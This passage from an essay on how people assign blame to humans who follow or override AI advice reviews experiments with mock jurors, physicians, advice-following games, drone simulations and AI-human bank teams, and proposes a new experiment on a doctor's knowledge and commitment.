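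The same calculation for Americans in 2023 gives 0.42 points for following the system and 0.29 for giving the standard dose. The pattern held, but the effect of following the system was about a third as large. People may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the difference could also arise because Tacconelli and colleagues worded their question a little differently and excluded nearly half of the Americans who took part. Among German adults, following the system added 0.30 points with the standard dose and 0.07 with the high one. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople and rated the doctor about equally reasonable whichever recommendation she accepted.

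Both experiments varied the recommendation and how the doctor responded to it, but not her knowledge, motives or control. The outcome was always bad. Participants learned that the system had regulatory approval but not how its accuracy compared with the doctor's.

The results seem to support the view that Ana is more blameworthy in variant A, where she overrides a better judge, than in variant C, where she follows one. But as Tobia and colleagues point out, the system was right whenever the doctor rejected its advice and wrong whenever she accepted it. Participants may have thought it unreasonable to reject a good system's advice, or they may have judged the doctor in hindsight for rejecting advice that turned out to be correct. Adding a version in which the doctor rejects the advice but either dose would have harmed the patient would help distinguish these explanations.

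### Missing what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In the case, a patient was suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also read the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

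In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Tobia and colleagues did not test a version without AI, so they could not tell whether accepting a recommendation made a doctor look better or rejecting it made her look worse. In the radiologist study, the effect came mainly from disagreement with the AI, which made the radiologist look worse. The AI's agreement helped her by only about six points, which could easily be chance. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people judged the brain-bleed case, or about 130 for each of the five versions.

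Bernstein calls the effect of disagreeing with the AI an "AI penalty". Jurors could have a good reason for this penalty, so it isn't necessarily a bias. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm about a bleed has had a warning that one who misses the bleed without AI never got. If direct blame depends on being aware of a serious and avoidable risk, the radiologist who was warned is usually more to blame.

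The experiment provides less evidence about variant C, in which Ana suspects cancer but sets her suspicion aside. A radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI also misses sees nothing wrong herself, so she has not deferred to the AI. Tobia and colleagues did not test setting aside one's own judgment either, because their doctor accepts a recommendation without first reaching a different conclusion.

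### Telling jurors how often the system is wrong

Some jurors also learned one of the AI's error rates. AuntMinnie reports a false omission rate of 1% (the share of scans the AI clears that contain the abnormality) and a false discovery rate of 50% (the share of its alarms that are false).

When both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, telling jurors the AI's false omission rate reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that they have "greater sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI" once they know it makes mistakes.

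This plausibly explains why an error rate might help a radiologist who overrides the AI. It fits the drop from a half to a third less well, because that radiologist did not contradict the AI. Perhaps jurors saw the 1% rate as a sign of how good the system was. If a system that is right about 99 of every 100 scans it clears had missed this bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see, and the radiologist's mistake was easier to forgive.

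Researchers could test this by telling some jurors that the rate was 20%. These jurors should be at least as sympathetic as before if they only need a reminder that AI is fallible, but less sympathetic if they are responding to the system's reliability.

A false discovery rate of 50% should not do much to excuse a radiologist who overrides an alarm, because it means that half of the patients the system flags have a brain bleed. She may have good evidence that a particular patient is not one of them, but the false discovery rate alone is a poor reason to ignore a 50% chance of a bleed.

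Of these manipulations, disclosing error rates comes closest to varying knowledge of the system's superiority. But it changes what the *jurors* know, while Variants A and B differ in what *Ana* knows, and a juror who hears an error rate may assume that the radiologist knew it too. Jurors also hear only the system's error rate, not the radiologist's, so they cannot tell which of the two was more accurate.

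### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein's team then tested whether changing how the radiologist works would reduce the penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient whose brain bleed the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a drug that made the bleed more dangerous. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

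The jurors sided with the patient in 74.7% of cases when the radiologist had read the scan once and in 52.9% when she had read it twice. The team had used the same hypothetical case in an earlier experiment, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In that experiment, the figure for a radiologist without AI was 56%, close to the 52.9% here, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the added blame for radiologists who use AI. However, the two experiments had different participants, which makes the comparison risky.

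The manipulation changed the radiologist's procedure rather than what she knew about the system, and it isn't obvious why the procedure mattered to jurors. They may have thought a radiologist who looks twice cares more about her patient, which would fit a quality-of-will account. Or they may have thought her conclusion was better supported, because the AI could not have influenced her first reading. The preprint acknowledges that the benefit might come from reading the scan before seeing the AI's result rather than from reading it twice. Testing a version in which she reads the scan twice after seeing the result would help show which matters.

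Whatever its cause, the effect seems too large to be a good guide to blame. Both radiologists dismissed the same correct alarm, and the one who had already written "no bleeding" might have dismissed it because she was attached to her first answer. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result is still a sensible precaution. AJMC (2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Health* and that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

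Some radiologists already expect to be blamed for overriding an AI system. In a survey reported in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 were concerned about their legal vulnerability when they did so. Interviews in the British health service for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* suggest this worry may fade. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so, partly because they had patients' histories and earlier images, which the software lacked. Patients and other service users expected people to become less tolerant of errors as they grew more confident in the software.

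### Advice that gives no new information

In the medical experiments, a recommendation is evidence about what will help the patient, but advice can also affect blame when it contains no such evidence. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had people choose between keeping 100 points, worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some people first read advice to choose one of the options, written by GPT-4 or another person.

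A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each participant judged all ten combinations of advice and choice, and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The table shows the average number of points participants spent to punish a selfish choice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From AI |
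|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without advice, the average punishment was 5.41. People who followed selfish advice received about a fifth less than that, and people who defied generous advice received more. Whether the advice came from a person or from AI made no detectable difference. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of one point.

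Participants also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). For people who had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was AI. Participants thus assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI, yet they punished people who followed human advice no less than those who followed AI advice. This could be because the difference was too small to be worth paying for. Also, the responsibility question asked participants to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. Leib and colleagues describe the responsibility results as exploratory.

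The experiment varied the source and content of the advice and what people did after reading it. Everyone knew exactly what each option would do, so ignorance cannot explain why following selfish advice led to less punishment. Leib and colleagues expected this result because people tend to see an act as less intentional when someone else has encouraged it. If that is right, ordinary judgments of blame depend on more than what a person knew.

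It doesn't follow that the decision-makers deserved a lighter punishment. "Someone told me to keep the money" is a weak excuse from a person who knew that the charity would get nothing. Ana has a better excuse in variant C, because the system's all-clear is evidence that her patient is healthy.

Participants may also dislike defiance for its own sake. They punished generous people slightly more for rejecting selfish advice than for following generous advice. When the advice came from an AI, for example, they spent 2.21 points punishing those who had rejected it and 1.74 punishing those who had followed it. It is hard to see what is wrong with ignoring a suggestion to be selfish. If jurors react the same way, part of the penalty for overriding a medical system may have nothing to do with the system's accuracy. The effect is small, though. Defying advice increased punishment by 0.50 points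 among people who chose generously, compared with 1.78 among those who chose selfishly.

### Having only one option

*Don't blame me* directly varied how much control participants had. The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, but an AI system let participants choose from six, four, two or only one of them, depending on their group. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

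Participants with one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt less knowledgeable. We calculate from the paper's test statistics that the number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers on responsibility, 21% on causation and 7% on knowledge.

Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options. People may therefore still feel responsible when a system narrows their options, as long as they have a real choice. The night-shift radiologist may feel that she has no choice but to accept the recommendation if she has no time to look at the scans.

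The effect on knowledge is more puzzling, because every group watched the same videos and saw the same information about the drone. Perhaps people don't separate knowledge from control as neatly as many philosophers do. Participants with one option may also have paid less attention, since they had less to decide. They had made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the system offered them only the right action, so their last crash may have surprised them more and left them feeling that they understood less.

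These participants judged themselves after a simulation in which nobody was hurt. A person can feel responsible without being to blame, like a lorry driver who hits someone through no fault of his own, and a reckless person may not feel responsible.

### Sharing responsibility with a machine

When people don't know who caused a mistake, they seem to assign more responsibility to a human who works with AI than to one who works with another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies of 296 to 602 participants each. In the scenario, a bank employee processes loans with either an AI system or a colleague, and the bank finds that the team has made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility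 for the employee.

In the first study, participants imagined that they were the employee. They gave themselves 47.8 points when their partner was an AI system and 40.8 when it was a colleague, a small effect (*d* = 0.24). In the second study, participants judged someone else as the employee. They gave the employee about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 with a human one (*d* = 0.71). The differences in the later studies were about 9 to 10 points.

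Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see AI as less autonomous than a human. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But the researchers measured these ratings without varying autonomy itself, so participants might have rated the employee as more autonomous because they already considered her more responsible. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they had not committed to an analysis plan in advance.

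Differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and *Don't blame me*, where involving an AI system could make people feel less responsible. In the drone experiment, the AI could leave a person with nothing to choose, while the bank employee seemed freer than her AI partner. We would expect both results if people connect responsibility with control. The small difference that Leib and colleagues found also fits this explanation, because people shifted less responsibility to AI advisers than to human ones.

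Participants in the bank studies had to divide a fixed number of points. Giving the employee 65 points instead of 51 may mean only that AI seems a poor candidate for responsibility, not that people would blame her more overall. The second study also varied the harm, from lending people more than they could repay to a filing error that made colleagues work overtime, and the employee's share hardly changed. This does not show that outcomes have no effect on blame, because people could be much angrier about the loans and still divide responsibility the same way.

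The results nonetheless give some support to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. Nothing in the story suggested that the employee had made the mistake, yet participants assigned her more of the responsibility when her partner was a machine.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied whether the person knew that the system was the better judge. In none of them had the person committed beforehand to defer to it, so they don't show whether people would blame Ana more for overriding the system after she had promised to follow it. They also didn't compare someone like the vain radiologist with someone like the concerned one, who takes the same risk with the same knowledge.

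An experiment on the first two gaps could use these four versions of Ana's case. In each, the system is more accurate than Ana and recommends a biopsy, but she sends the patient home, and the patient has cancer.

| | No commitment | The hospital requires her to follow the system |
|---|---|---|
| She has no idea how accurate it is | Variant B | She breaks a rule that nobody has explained to her |
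| She knows it is more accurate than she is | Variant A | She breaks a rule and knows the reason for it |

If people care only about knowledge, they would blame Ana more in the bottom row, and the rule would make no difference. If they care only about broken rules, they would blame her more in the right-hand column, whatever she knew. They might also think the rule matters more when she knows the reason for it, because she can then no longer use her confidence in her own reading as an excuse.

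In four more versions, Ana could suspect cancer but follow the system when it wrongly recommends against a biopsy. Participants should rate separately how much they blame her for sending the patient home and how much they blame the hospital for its rule. Otherwise, a low rating for Ana could mean either that people excuse everyone or that they blame the managers instead. More versions in which Ana adopts the rule herself would show whether people trace blame back to that decision.

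Nyilasy and colleagues aimed for about 150 participants per version, so the first eight versions would need 1,200 people. Testing whether knowledge changes the effect of the rule would probably take more people. The researchers would also have to tell participants Ana's error rate and the system's, and check that they understood what she knew at the time. Some versions should end with a healthy patient, so that the researchers can separate blame for the risk Ana took from blame for the cancer.
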